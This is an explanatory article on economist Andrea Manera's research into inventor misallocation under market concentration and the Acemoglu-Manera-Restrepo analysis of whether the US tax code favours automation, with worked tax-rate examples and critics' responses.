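# Andrea Manera: an economist's work on taxation, automation and labor markets

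## Who is Andrea Manera?

Andrea Manera is an Italian economist who studies how taxes, labor law and competition affect which technologies firms adopt. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2022 and joined the research department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) the same year. In his best-known work, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Manera, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that the US tax system favors capital over labor, and that firms have therefore automated more than is good for society.

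Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers did before, such as a robot that welds cars or a program that processes invoices a clerk used to type in. Giving the same worker a better drill is not automation. Economists study automation partly because it can affect the labor share, the part of national or business income that goes to workers as pay. When a robot replaces a welder, the firm stops paying the welder and some of that money goes to the robot's owner, so the firm's labor share falls. The effect on the whole country's labor share is harder to determine, because cheaper cars may sell in larger numbers and create work in other tasks, and the welder may find another job.

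Taxes affect automation because firms compare what workers and machines cost after tax. Suppose a worker would do a task for $40,000 a year and a machine would do it for $42,000. Without taxes, the firm hires the worker. A 10 percent payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $44,000, so if the machine is untaxed, the firm buys it even though it costs more before tax. Labor rules also affect the decision, because a firm that expects dismissals to be slow or costly will count that expense when deciding whether to hire at all.

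### Training and posts

According to his website, Manera studied for a bachelor's degree in economics and social sciences at Bocconi University in Milan from September 2010 to November 2013, with an exchange semester at Columbia University in New York in the spring of 2013. His final project, under the economist Tito Boeri, was on German vocational training and its effect on wages and employment. He stayed at Bocconi for a master's degree, which he finished in December 2015. His master's thesis was on "lumpy" investment, in which firms buy equipment in occasional large batches instead of a little at a time, and its effect on the economy as a whole. He returned to the question of how hard it is for a firm to change its stock of machines in his later work on robots.

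Manera worked at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in London in the summer of 2015, while he was a master's student, and again from January to July 2016, after the degree. His team covered Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He wrote reports on those economies, built measures of underlying inflation and estimated how much changes in the exchange rate affect prices.

Manera entered the doctoral program at MIT in September 2016 and finished in May 2022. His thesis was titled "Essays in Innovation, Automation, and Growth" (MIT, 2022). His advisers were Acemoglu and Martin Beraja of MIT and John Van Reenen of the London School of Economics. He taught undergraduate macroeconomics in the fall of 2018, then microeconomics and public policy until the spring of 2020, and helped with a graduate course on research and communication. He was also a research assistant to Beraja in the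 spring of 2018, Alp Simsek from the summer of 2019 to the summer of 2020, and Acemoglu in the fall of 2020. The tax paper was already out by that fall, so Manera was Acemoglu's co-author before the assistantship he lists.

In September 2022 Manera became an economist in the Development Macroeconomics division of the IMF's research department. He describes this as his current post, but the newest dated entries on the site are from November 2022, so it is good evidence that he held the post at the end of that year but much weaker evidence that he still does.

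### "Competing for Inventors"

Economists applying for their first job after a doctorate submit one paper as a sample of their best work. Manera's was "Competing for Inventors: Market Concentration and the Misallocation of Innovative Talent", which he last revised in November 2022. In it, he examines whether too many inventors work in the wrong industries.

In recent decades, productivity has grown more slowly than it did for much of the twentieth century, and many markets have become more concentrated, with a few firms making a larger share of sales. Manera proposes that these trends are linked because dominant companies in concentrated sectors have drawn away inventors who would have achieved more in competitive sectors.

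His evidence covers the years 1997 to 2012. Sectors in which concentration rose took on a disproportionate share of researchers, while the productivity of research and development (R&D) in those sectors fell. Manera measures this productivity by growth per inventor and by forward citations, the references that later patents make to an earlier one. Economists use forward citations as a rough gauge of how much others could build on an invention.

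A made-up example shows why this would slow the whole economy. Suppose a country has 100 inventors. Fifty work in competitive sectors and each adds two units of growth, while the other fifty work in concentrated sectors and each adds one, for a total of 150. If ten inventors move from the competitive sectors to the concentrated ones, the total drops to 140, even though the country has the same number of inventors and they are as skilled and hardworking as before.

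Manera estimates that the actual shift of inventors accounts for nearly 30 percent of the slowdown in the growth of output per worker over the period. If growth had slowed by one percentage point a year, for example, the shift would explain about 0.3 of that point, and other causes would explain the rest.

The estimate is uncertain because it depends on what the inventors would have produced elsewhere, which nobody can observe. The pattern across sectors could also arise because ideas became harder to find in some fields. Firms there would need more researchers to make the same progress, and only large firms may be able to afford them. Concentration and research staff would then rise as research productivity fell, even if no company lured talent away from a better use. Manera's sector figures fit both this explanation and his own.

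Manera builds a Schumpeterian growth model, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as a process in which newcomers with better products drive out established firms. In such models, a leading firm earns monopoly profits until a rival overtakes it, usually through research. In Manera's model, leading firms also use inventors for what he calls "defensive patenting", taking out patents to hamper their competitors' research.

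A defensive patent protects profits a firm already earns, so it can be worth a great deal to the firm while adding almost nothing to what the economy produces. Companies with more to protect can afford to pay inventors more, and competitive industries with thin profits will struggle to match their offers. Manera reports that the patterns in his data arise naturally in a model with this incentive. That makes the explanation coherent, but it does not establish that defensive patenting is what happened, since other models can usually generate the same patterns.

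He then calibrates the model, choosing its numbers so that it reproduces measured features of the economy, and finds that a planner who wanted the fastest possible growth would subsidize research by entrants in highly concentrated sectors. This narrow target makes sense because a subsidy for all research would also help dominant firms pay for their defensive patents. But the fastest growth is not always best for people, since research takes money and skilled labor that could serve other purposes today. A planner who took those other uses into account might choose a smaller subsidy.

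### Two studies of the same question

Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago and Nathan Goldschlag of the US Census Bureau reached a similar conclusion in 2023 using very different data. They linked the job histories of more than 760,000 American inventors to census records, which let them follow individuals, whereas Manera had compared sectors. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (2023), the Becker Friedman Institute's brief on their study, reports that when an established firm hires an inventor, the inventor's earnings rise by 12.6 percent compared with a move to a young firm, and innovative output falls by 6 to 11 percent. Promotion into management does not explain the drop. Over time, inventors have also become more concentrated in large established firms and less likely to start their own companies.

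If ideas had merely become harder to find, we would not expect the finding that inventors earn more and produce less because they joined an older company. The higher pay alone proves little, since large firms tend to pay more for most kinds of work, but higher pay combined with lower output is stronger evidence. Still, the support for Manera is indirect. Akcigit and Goldschlag sort firms by age and size, while he sorts sectors by concentration, and an old, large firm can face plenty of competition.

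Their mechanism also differs from his. In their model, an inventor can sell a new idea either to an entrant, who will use it to displace the established firm, or to the established firm. The established firm pays more to keep the idea from the entrant and then leaves it unused. In Manera's model, the dominant firm has its inventors work on patents that obstruct other inventors. The difference should be visible in patent records, because shelving ideas would reduce the number of patents, while defensive patenting would produce many that few later inventors build on. Both practices could be common at the same time.

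A more recent study complicates this account. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco (2026), in *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated*, matched US patents from 1976 to 2018 with the accounts of about 8,200 listed companies. They measured each inventor's productivity by citations to their past patents. More productive inventors were relatively more likely to work in competitive industries, and less productive ones in concentrated industries.

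This finding is compatible with Manera's because a sector can attract more than its share of inventors but less than its share of the best ones. Manera counts how many researchers sectors gained over fifteen years as they became more concentrated, while Guccione and Roldan-Blanco compare the quality of inventors across kinds of industry. They distinguish their question from earlier work on changes over time, in which they include his paper.

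If so, however, it bears on the 30 percent, because part of the weak research record of concentrated sectors may come from the people who work there rather than from what their employers ask of them. Moving those people into competitive industries would then achieve less than the average record of those industries suggests. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco also used a statistical method that separates inventors' own contributions, which follow them between jobs, from those of their employers. Inventors accounted for 85 percent of the variation in yearly inventive output that the method could explain, and firms accounted for 8 percent. A loss of 6 to 11 percent on joining an established firm is consistent with a modest role for the employer.

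The allocation of inventors still matters. A heavily cited patent adds to growth only if some firm uses the idea, and citations do not record that. In the model of Guccione and Roldan-Blanco, dominant firms hire many of the best inventors to discourage competitors, and have little reason to use their ideas. The obstacles that keep good inventors from the firms most eager to use their ideas reduce the model economy's growth by 32 percent, or almost a full percentage point a year. This figure resembles Manera's, but his is a share of a slowdown between two dates, while theirs is the gap between the economy as it is and a hypothetical one in which inventors and firms find each other without friction.

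The two papers differ on policy. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco find that the best subsidy for firms' spending on putting ideas into practice would raise growth by 0.74 percentage points, while the best subsidy for inventors' own research costs would raise it by 0.12. Neither subsidy is specific to entrants. If defensive patenting is as common as Manera thinks, a general subsidy would partly fund more of it. This is hard to settle with Guccione and Roldan-Blanco's data, because most companies listed on a stock exchange are no longer entrants.

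### Other papers

Manera's main papers on automation are all joint work. The tax paper appeared in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* in spring 2020. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Fornino and Manera (2019) asked when a firm that could use robots would still hire people. The article was later published in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* and is also the first chapter of Fornino's MIT thesis, *Essays in Macroeconomics*, which Acemoglu and Beraja supervised. Manera and Martina Uccioli wrote "Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption" (2021), on how European firms changed their innovation after governments revised the rules on temporary work.

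## How heavily does the United States tax workers and machines?

Manera was still a graduate student when he, Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote their paper on the US tax code. They needed a model of how firms decide which work to automate, and tax rates on labor and capital to put into it. Neither rate appears in the tax code. A firm that buys a robot is subject to corporate income tax, deducts the robot's cost on a schedule and may deduct interest, and the investors who financed it then owe personal taxes on what they earn. Much of the paper is about combining these rules into a single tax rate.

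### A model made of tasks

Acemoglu and colleagues use a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and either labor or capital can do each one. They arrange the tasks along a line from 0 to 1. The output of task x is

y(x) = ψₗ(x) · l(x) + ψₖ(x) · k(x)

where l(x) and k(x) are the amounts of labor and capital in the task, and ψₗ(x) and ψₖ(x) are what one unit of each produces there. The plus sign means that a worker can fully replace a machine in the task, or the reverse. The order of the tasks depends on the ratio ψₗ(x)/ψₖ(x), which measures labor's comparative advantage and rises along the line. Adding up columns of figures would sit near 0 and calming an angry customer near 1.

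Firms assign each task x to labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. If a unit of labor costs w and a unit of capital costs R, capital is cheaper when labor's productivity relative to capital's, ψₗ(x)/ψₖ(x), is below w/R. This ratio rises with x, so capital does the tasks below a single threshold, θ, and labor does the tasks above it. Taxes that make labor more expensive relative to capital raise θ, which means more tasks are automated.

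A firm can also use more capital without automating anything new. Suppose a bakery mixes batter by machine and decorates cakes by hand. If it buys a bigger mixer, θ doesn't change. The bakery can make more cakes, so it will want more decorators. If it buys a decorating machine instead, which also counts as investment, θ rises and the decorators lose work.

This result depends on how easily firms can substitute one task for another. Acemoglu and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which means that when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms raise its relative use by only about 5 percent. More of one task is therefore of little use without more of the others. In this task-based model, automation can lower both the demand for labor and wages, and it always lowers the labor share, whereas in the standard model, which has capital and labor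 but no tasks, more productive machines always raise the demand for labor.

The model also implies that a firm gains very little from the last task it automates, because at that threshold a worker and a machine cost the same. If a decorator's work on a cake costs $10 and a machine can do it for $9.90, the bakery saves ten cents and the decorator loses $10 of work. Such "so-so automation" displaces workers but raises productivity little, which is why the authors consider an automation tax. However, the model has only one kind of worker, so its results concern total employment and not which workers lose their jobs.

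### The tax on a machine

The effective tax rate on capital is the gap between what a machine earns for the firm and what investors finally keep, as a share of what the machine earns:

τᵏ = 1 − r / rᶠ

Here rᶠ is the machine's yearly earnings minus its loss in value, per dollar of cost, and r is the investors' return after all taxes.

Corporate tax takes a share τᶜ of profit, but the firm can deduct the machine's cost from its taxable profit, usually over several years. Acemoglu and colleagues write α for the present value of these depreciation allowances per dollar of cost. A deduction ten years from now is worth less than one today, so α is below 1 unless the firm can deduct the full cost immediately. Bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct much or all of the cost in the first year, raises α to 1 or close to it.

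If shareholders supply the money and want a return of rᵉ before their personal taxes, each dollar of machine must earn

(1 − ατᶜ) / (1 − τᶜ) × (rᵉ + δ)

a year, where δ is the machine's yearly loss in value. The top of the fraction is what the machine costs the firm after the tax saving from the deduction, and the bottom is the part of each dollar of earnings that the firm keeps. If the firm borrows instead, it can deduct the interest as well, so rᵇ(1 − τᶜ) replaces rᵉ, where rᵇ is the interest rate. Personal tax then takes a share of the dividends, capital gains or interest that investors receive.

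This example applies the paper's figures to $1,000 of equipment. The corporate tax rate is 17.5 percent, and shareholders pay 15 percent tax and want a real return of 4.36 percent. The equipment wears out at 13.9 percent a year and the price of new equipment falls by 1 percent a year, so the equipment loses 1 − 0.99 × 0.861, or 14.76 percent, of its value each year.

With a full first-year deduction, the firm saves $175 in tax, so the equipment costs it $825. Because the firm pays 82.5 percent of the cost and keeps 82.5 percent of the earnings, its rate of return is the same as if there were no corporate tax. The equipment must earn $191.21 a year, of which $147.61 makes up for its loss in value and $43.60 goes to shareholders. Shareholders pay 15 percent of that in tax and keep $37.06, so the effective rate is 15 percent.

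If the deductions are worth only 80 percent of the cost, the firm saves $140 in tax and the equipment costs it $860, but it keeps only 82.5 percent of the earnings. To give shareholders the same return, the equipment must earn $199.32, or $51.71 after the loss in value. Shareholders still keep $37.06, so the effective tax rate is 28.3 percent.

For investment financed with debt, the paper uses an interest rate of 4.21 percent after inflation and a tax rate of 16.84 percent for bondholders. With a full deduction, the firm saves more tax on interest than bondholders pay. Bondholders therefore keep slightly more than the equipment has to earn, which means the government is subsidizing the investment.

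| Finance and value of deductions | Yearly earnings needed, after loss in value | Investors keep | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, 100% of cost | $43.60 | $37.06 | 15.0% |
| Equity, 80% of cost | $51.71 | $37.06 | 28.3% |
| Debt, 100% of cost | $34.73 | $35.01 | −0.8% |
| Debt, 80% of cost | $42.47 | $35.01 | 17.6% |

The 80 percent here is an illustrative value of α, not 80 percent bonus depreciation. With an 80 percent bonus, the firm still deducts the other fifth of the cost in later years. For equipment with a ten-year tax life, the ordinary schedule allows the firm to deduct 10 percent of the cost in the first year, 18 percent in the second, 14.4 percent in the third and so on. At a discount rate of 4.36 percent, these deductions are worth about 86 percent of the cost, which gives an effective tax rate of about 25 percent on equity. An 80 percent bonus would raise α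 to about 0.97 and lower the rate to about 17 percent.

These rates can exaggerate how much a change in the law matters to a firm. In the equity example, the effective rate falls from 28 to 15 percent, but the equipment's required yearly earnings fall only about 4 percent, from $199.32 to $191.21. A firm would compare that yearly cost with a worker's pay. The capital rate is a share of the machine's net return, which is a small part of its yearly cost, while the labor rate is a share of everything the firm pays the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues note that they could have measured the capital tax against gross returns instead. The rates in the two equity examples would then be about 7 and 3 percent, which makes machines look even more lightly taxed relative to workers but makes changes in depreciation rules look less important.

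### The tax on a worker

For labor, the effective rate is the share of total compensation that the worker does not get, or does not value:

τˡ = [salary × (τʰ + τᵖ) + benefits × (1 − φ)] / compensation

The personal income tax rate τʰ is about 10 percent, the average for people below the 95th percentile of income, and the payroll tax rate τᵖ is 15.3 percent. Employer contributions to pensions and health insurance are exempt from these taxes, but workers may value them at less than they cost. Based on earlier studies, Acemoglu and colleagues set φ at 0.65, meaning that workers value a dollar of benefits at 65 cents, and they treat the other 35 cents as a tax.

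A hypothetical worker costs a firm $60,000 a year, with $54,000 in salary and $6,000 in benefits. Taxes on the salary are $13,662, and the lost value of the benefits is $2,100. Together they equal about 26 percent of compensation, close to the paper's main estimate of 25.5 percent.

The paper's upper figure of 33.5 percent includes public support that people lose when they find work. The economists Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers had estimated that a person without a job cost the government an average of $4,900 a year, roughly 8 percent of a typical worker's compensation. Losing that support reduces the gain from working as much as an 8 percent tax would.

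Both estimates treat the payroll tax as a pure loss to the worker, but paying it also earns the worker a claim to a Social Security pension. If workers value that claim, the true rate is lower. The value of benefits also varies between workers, since one with a sick child might value health insurance at more than its cost, while a healthy 25-year-old might prefer the cash.

### From 20 percent to 5 percent

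Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective tax rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. They attribute about half the decline to more generous depreciation allowances. Much of the rest presumably came from lower corporate taxes, since by their measure the average rate corporations paid fell from 35 percent in 2000 to 17.5 percent in 2018. The effective tax rate on labor stayed near 25.5 percent.

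The average tax rate on machines is 5 percent, lower than the 15 percent in the equity example, because it covers several kinds of firm and financing. Many American businesses are "pass-throughs", such as partnerships, which owe no corporate tax because their owners pay personal tax on the profits. The formula gives a rate of zero for a pass-through that can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately and whose owners supply the money. The rate is slightly below zero for equipment that corporations finance with debt.

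These calculations use the average tax rate that corporations actually paid instead of the statutory rate, which was 21 percent in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues chose the average because many corporations pay less than the statutory rate. They treat it as a summary of the rates that different firms face on an extra dollar of profit. This is reasonable if a firm pays little because it has losses, since an extra dollar may then go untaxed for years. It is less reasonable if the firm pays little because of deductions it would get whether or not it earned the extra dollar. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) uses the 21 percent rate for corporations.

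With a full first-year deduction, using the statutory corporate rate instead of the average rate doesn't change the estimated tax on equity-financed machines, because the corporate rate drops out of the formula. For debt-financed machines, the statutory rate raises the estimated subsidy from about 1 percent to about 5, because the interest deduction is worth more. When the deductions are worth 80 percent of the cost, the statutory rate raises the estimated tax on equity-financed machines from 28 to 31 percent. Using average rates therefore tends to lower that estimate in years without a full deduction, such as most of the 2010s.

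The economist Eric Zwick raised a further problem in a comment published with the article by Acemoglu and colleagues in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*. Bonus depreciation lets firms take deductions earlier but does not increase the total, so a firm that deducts more this year will pay more tax later. Zwick worried that a rate based on each year's tax revenue would include the lower payments now and miss the higher ones later. The published paper subtracts depreciation allowances from profits before calculating the rate. If these are the allowances firms claimed on their tax returns, profits and revenue fall together and most of the problem disappears. If they are estimates of actual wear, the same tax break is counted twice, once in the corporate rate and again in α. Zwick accepted that the tax burden on capital had fallen over time, but doubted that capital was taxed much more lightly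 than in the early 1980s, when firms also had an investment tax credit.

### Bonus depreciation since 2017

Congress introduced 30 percent bonus depreciation in 2002 and raised it to 50 percent the next year. It brought back the 50 percent bonus in 2008 and kept it for most years until 2017, but allowed a full deduction from September 2010 to the end of 2011. The 2017 reform raised the bonus to 100 percent from 2018 to 2022 and scheduled it to fall to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024, 40 percent in 2025, 20 percent in 2026 and zero from 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025).

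The last steps never took effect for most new purchases. In July 2025 Congress restored the full deduction for eligible property that a firm acquires after January 19, 2025, and the IRS (2026), the federal tax agency, describes the change as permanent. Most eligible property that a firm acquired earlier but first used in 2025 qualifies for only a 40 percent deduction, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 4562*, the form on which firms claim depreciation.

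The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (October 2026) gives the tax rates "today" as 25.5 percent for labor and 5 percent for software and equipment, but both are estimates from the 2020 paper. The 5 percent figure was probably too low for purchases during the phase-down. It is more plausible again now that firms can deduct the full cost, but it is not a new measurement.

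The Congressional Research Service has more recently estimated that the effective tax rate on corporate equipment, financed with a typical mix of equity and debt, was 10.8 percent under the rules for 2025 before the new law and is 3.3 percent after it. For corporate software, the new rate is 1.8 percent. These estimates exclude pass-through businesses, so they are not a direct update of the 5 percent figure, but they also show a very low tax on the kinds of capital firms use to automate.

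The 3.3 percent average combines very different rates for equity and debt. The Congressional Research Service estimates a rate of 9.3 percent on corporate equipment if shareholders pay for it and −21.2 percent if the firm borrows. The subsidy for debt is much larger than in the worked example partly because firms can deduct all the interest they pay, including the part that only makes up for inflation. Acemoglu and colleagues use an inflation-adjusted interest rate, so their formula leaves out this advantage. Much of the interest also goes to savers who owe no tax on it.

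Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, attributes the 5 percent figure largely to a failure to account for the timing of deductions. Zwick's concern about the corporate rate gives this some support. But α already measures timing, and the Congressional Research Service, which also discounts later deductions and uses the statutory rate, gets an even lower figure for corporate equipment. Michel's stronger point is that firms also deduct wages immediately, so a full deduction for machines gives them the same treatment. In the equity example, corporate tax adds nothing to the cost of the machine. The remaining difference comes from payroll and personal taxes, which the paper estimates are heavier on workers than on investors.

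The labor estimate has had no comparable update. Michel cites a US Treasury figure of 17 percent for the average federal tax on labor. That figure covers only income and payroll taxes, while the 25.5 percent estimate also includes the benefits that workers do not fully value.

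## Would different taxes, or a tax on automation, raise employment?

It can make sense to tax workers more heavily than machines if a capital tax would greatly reduce investment while a labor tax would hardly change how much people work. Manera and his co-authors therefore had to work out what the two rates should be. In their model, a planner sets both taxes to make households as well off as possible while raising a fixed amount of revenue.

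### The two optimal taxes

The formulas that Acemoglu and colleagues derive are

τᵏ / (1 − τᵏ) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × 1/εᵏ

τˡ / (1 − τˡ) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × 1/εˡ − ϱ / (1 + μ)

The left side of each formula is the tax divided by what remains after it, so a 20 percent tax appears as 0.25. The supply elasticities, εᵏ for capital and εˡ for labor, are the percentages by which supply rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 percent. μ is the cost to society of raising one more dollar of revenue, beyond the dollar itself. The tax is lower when the elasticity is higher, because people cut back more on working or saving in response to the tax.

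The last term, which contains ϱ, accounts for labor market friction. Wage bargaining, for example, can hold pay above what people without jobs would accept, so firms hire too few of them. A labor tax makes this worse, so the planner lowers the tax to compensate.

Acemoglu and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.7 for labor and 0.65 for capital. The capital figure comes from studies of how much wealth people accumulate when wealth taxes change, in countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands. The economists set ϱ at 0.15 because workers who lose a job typically suffer a lasting drop in earnings of 5 to 25 percent, which suggests that the job paid more than their next best option. Some of that drop may instead reflect skills that were useful only at the old firm, but the main conclusions still hold when ϱ is halved.

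With these values, μ is about 0.31 and μ/(1 + μ) is about 0.236. Dividing by 0.65 gives 0.363 for capital, which corresponds to a tax of 26.65 percent. For labor, dividing by 0.7 gives 0.337, and subtracting 0.115 for the friction leaves 0.223, which corresponds to a tax of 18.22 percent. The paper estimates that the actual rates in the 2010s were 10 percent on capital and 25.5 percent on labor.

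Most of the difference between the two optimal rates comes from the friction. Without it, the formulas imply optimal rates of roughly 20 percent on labor and 21 percent on capital, which would raise the same revenue. The actual system would still tax labor too much, though by less.

### When an automation tax helps

If both taxes were at their optimal rates, the planner would not interfere with automation. The taxes would still prevent some work, but the planner would already have weighed the gain from an additional hour of work against the revenue lost in encouraging it, so pushing firms to use workers instead of machines would bring no further benefit. This result assumes that the friction is the same in every task. In a companion paper, then still in progress, the three economists argued that it varies, which can justify discouraging automation even under optimal taxes.

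The tax paper's case for an automation tax applies when the labor tax is too high and the government cannot cut it enough. If the bakery in the earlier example replaces its $10 decorator with the $9.90 machine, and the decorator finds no other work, the bakery gains ten cents. The decorator loses $1.12, the difference between the $7.45 left after a 25.5 percent tax and the $6.33 the decorator would have accepted, given a friction of 15 percent. The government loses $2.55 in labor tax, less the small amount of tax it collects on the machine.

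A small automation tax stops only the projects that save firms the least, so it costs them little and preserves work worth much more. As the tax rises, it also stops projects with larger savings, and the losses eventually outweigh the gains. Acemoglu and colleagues put the best rate at 10.15 percent if no other tax changes. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. The bakery would keep its decorator if the machine cost $9.90 per cake, but not if it cost $8.

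In a 2020 policy brief, the three economists gave retail self-checkout as an example of so-so technology, according to MIT Sloan's *Are U.S. Companies Overinvesting in Automation*. The store saves some money on wages, but customers still have to scan the goods.

Raising the low general capital tax would also raise the tax on the bakery's mixer, which creates work for decorators. If the labor tax cannot fall, the best policy in the model is to tax the decorating machine and make the mixer cheaper. The planner adds an automation tax of 12.9 percent and cuts the general capital tax from 10 to 8.39 percent, even though the best capital tax would be 26.65 percent if the labor tax could change too.

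The automation tax applies only to tasks in which people still have a substantial advantage, whereas a robot tax would apply to every robot, including those that do work people are poorly suited to.

### How many jobs?

Acemoglu and colleagues compare four reforms with the tax system of the 2010s:

| Reform | Labor tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labor share, points | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
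| Optimal taxes | 18.22% | 26.65% | none | +4.02% | +0.78 | +0.38% |
| Automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 | +0.09% |
| Automation tax, lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 | +0.14% |
| Automation tax, lower labor tax | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +2.54 | +0.18% |

The welfare gains are small. A gain of 0.38 percent is equivalent to a 0.38 percent rise in household consumption, or $228 a year for a household that spends $60,000. People who work more give up time they valued. The higher capital tax also leaves the economy with about 7 percent less capital, so output after depreciation rises by only 0.44 percent.

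Reduced automation explains only part of the extra employment. Optimal taxes lower θ, the threshold below which machines do the tasks, from 0.276 to 0.265. An automation tax combined with a lower capital tax reduces θ to the same level but raises employment by only 1.59 percent. Most of the difference presumably comes from the lower labor tax, which makes workers cheaper in every task and gives people more reason to work.

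The labor share rises more under the automation tax than under optimal taxes, which include a higher capital tax. That tax raises the cost of the tasks machines perform, and because firms cannot easily do without those tasks, they spend a larger share of their income on them. Someone who mainly wanted to raise the labor share might therefore prefer the automation tax. The planner in the model does not favor wages over the return on capital, because a single representative household receives both.

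The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. In the draft for the March 2020 Brookings conference, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the optimal taxes were 9 percent on labor and 22 percent on capital, and that they would raise employment by 6.5 percent. In the published paper, the rise is 4.02 percent, but it is 6.07 percent if the labor tax includes the public support that people lose when they find work. It is 5.73 percent if people also respond to lower taxes by getting more education.

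### The cost of a job

Congress cut taxes on capital several times after 2000, partly to create jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues used their model to estimate what those cuts achieved and what other reforms could have done. The three alternatives in the table would have cost the government as much revenue as the capital tax cuts enacted up to the mid-2010s.

| Change from the tax system of 2000 | Employment | Revenue lost per job |
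|---|---|---|
| Capital tax cuts up to the mid-2010s | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| The same, plus the 2017 cuts | +1.47% | $169,857 |
| Labor tax cut from 25.5% to 21.09% | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Lower capital tax with an 11.42% automation tax | +2.43% | $67,316 |
| Optimal taxes | +5.06% | $32,378 |

The second row combines two rounds of cuts. The 2017 cuts alone cost close to $190,000 per job. Capital tax cuts create fewer jobs per dollar than labor tax cuts, partly because they encourage automation while labor tax cuts discourage it.

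Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, suspected that the estimated cost of the capital tax cuts was too high, again because of the timing of deductions. In his published comment, he added that official estimates put the ten-year cost of the 2017 depreciation changes at less than a tenth of the cost of the corporate rate cut. The costs per job are therefore more useful for ranking the policies than for forecasting their effect on the budget.

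### How much would the supply of capital fall?

Zwick mainly objected to the elasticity of capital supply, which was 0.67 in the conference draft. He cited a 2008 study by the economists Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro that estimated it at 6 to 14. At the conference, the economist Robert Hall also thought a figure below one was extremely low, because wealthy people supply most of the capital in rich countries and we can learn little about their saving from the typical household's.

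Under the paper's formulas, the tax rates of the 2010s would have been optimal if the elasticity were about 2.8, and would have taxed capital too heavily if it were higher. With the 5 percent capital tax that followed the 2017 reform, the threshold is about 5.9. The House and Shapiro range lies above both figures, so if that range were right, the paper's conclusion would be wrong.

There is good reason to doubt that the elasticity of capital supply is as high as 2.8. House and Shapiro studied a temporary tax break, which, unlike a permanent change, gives firms a strong reason to bring forward purchases they would have made anyway. Acemoglu replied to Hall that capital may look very elastic to an individual firm, while the total amount that households save responds much less. He said that the best studies find an elasticity of around 0.7, but admitted that the evidence is noisy. Even for the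 very wealthy, the Danish study behind the paper's figure implies a long-run elasticity of 1.15, or 1.9 if investments earn a higher return, both below 2.8.

Commenting on the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, Lawrence Katz of Harvard noted that capital can move abroad, so its supply to the United States may respond more strongly to taxes than its supply to the world. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that their estimates come from wealth tax studies in small, open economies and so presumably include such movements. However, people generally owe wealth tax wherever their capital is invested, so a Danish saver may gain little by investing in Germany. A firm can escape a US tax on machines by putting them in Mexico. The wealth tax studies could therefore understate how strongly the supply of capital to the United States would respond to a tax on machines.

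Katz also thought that the labor elasticity might be lower than the paper allows, and that the friction may have shrunk as American workers lost bargaining power. Neither point is likely to reverse the result on its own. If the capital elasticity were 1, the labor elasticity would have to be below about 0.23 for the result to reverse, which is half the lowest value the paper considers. With no friction, the capital elasticity at which the result reverses falls from 2.8 to about 2.2.

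Zwick also objected that the model has friction in the labor market but none in the market for capital, although there is a large corporate finance literature on why good projects fail to attract funding. If firms already invest too little, a higher capital tax would make the problem worse. The published paper includes a test with equal friction in both markets, and the gains in employment and welfare fall by about half.

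Zwick's doubts about the 10 percent tax rate on capital affect the size of the gains more than their direction. At the paper's elasticities, a labor tax of 25.5 percent is too high relative to the capital tax unless the capital tax rate is above 32 percent. Zwick thought that reasonable changes to the assumptions would alter the numbers, but that the qualitative results were more reliable.

### Does taxing investment hurt workers?

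Watson argues against the proposal in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation, a US research group. He cites a study of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 in which robots raised productivity and wages without changing total hours of work, though there was some evidence that they harmed low-skilled workers. He also notes that cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches and the tellers moved to other work.

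Such evidence is about the average effect of a technology, but Acemoglu and colleagues make a claim about the last tasks that firms automate. Robots could be very useful on average even if the least useful tenth of them were a waste. To show that the tax system causes too much automation, one would want evidence about those last tasks, and the paper has none. The economist Olivier Blanchard was disappointed by this at the conference. He had hoped for a comparison of countries or industries with different taxes, to see whether they chose different technologies.

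Watson also argues that capital may not be taxed more lightly than labor, because the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found only a slightly higher average rate on labor in 2018. But he also says that a full first-year deduction reduces the tax on a break-even investment to zero, which he prefers to a tax on the normal return. A firm deciding whether to buy one more machine considers this marginal rate, so he and Acemoglu and colleagues largely agree about the facts on this point but disagree about whether so low a rate is good.

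Watson bases this on the common view among economists that investment eventually raises wages and so should not be taxed. In many models that produce this result, the government can build up assets and fund its spending from the income. Acemoglu and colleagues assume instead that it must balance its budget. Without that assumption, the long-run tax on capital does fall to zero, but the friction then makes it optimal to subsidize labor, which is even further from the actual tax system.

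The Tax Foundation estimates, using its model, that making bonus depreciation permanent and letting firms deduct research costs immediately would create 230,000 full-time jobs. This is consistent with the paper, in which capital tax cuts also create jobs. The dispute is over whether a payroll tax cut would create more jobs for the same money.

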